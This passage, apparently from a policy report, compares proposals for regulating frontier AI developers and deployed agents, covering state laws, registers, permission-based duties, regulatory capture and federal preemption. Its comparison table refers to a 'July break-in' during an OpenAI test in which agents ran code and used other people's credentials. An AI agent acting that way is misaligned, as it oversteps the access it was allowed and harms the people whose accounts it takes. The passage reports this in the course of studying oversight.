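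Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 would apparently burden Anthropic more than most competitors. McCandlish expects it to cover more Claude models because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. But large companies can usually afford lawyers and auditors more easily than new competitors. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape rules to suit themselves. The charge is weaker against the state laws, because their $500 million revenue threshold exempts most newcomers.

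Advisers and evaluators have interests too. Auditors would gain work from the Illinois law, and security companies and consultants such as Tsipursky would gain from duties on deployers. That is a reason to check their claims about what compliance would cost others, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

### Combining the rules

The approaches cover different situations, as the July break-in and the invoice agent illustrate.

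| Approach | The OpenAI test that led to the July break-in | The building-supplies firm's invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Internal risk summaries if the model was above the threshold; a duty to report the incident is doubtful | No duties on the firm |
| Hadfield's model register | Not covered, because OpenAI did not plan to offer the research model | The firm checks that its model is on the register |
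| Hadfield's agent register | Little effect, because the agents used other people's credentials | A public identity links the agent to the firm |
| Tsipursky's duties based on permissions | Isolation and logs, because the agents could run code | Human approval for high-impact payments, limited credentials and logs |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's regulation of the developer | Covers the whole test and how staff handled warnings | No duties on the firm |

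Most of these rules could coexist, and different officials could enforce them. New York's financial regulator will supervise frontier developers, while California and Illinois have given their emergency agencies a similar role. A banking regulator could set conditions for payment agents without taking staff from any office that reads developers' safety plans, unless one department does both jobs.

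A national law on developers could still block state rules on agents if it overrode too much state law. Winter and Bullock criticise a 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing nearly all their AI regulation for ten years. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The ban could have blocked state rules on payment agents with no federal rule to replace them. OpenAI's plan is narrower and would override only state laws on the frontier risks that the federal law covers. Anthropic's leaked draft would also have overridden some state laws, but the company told The Next Web that the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.
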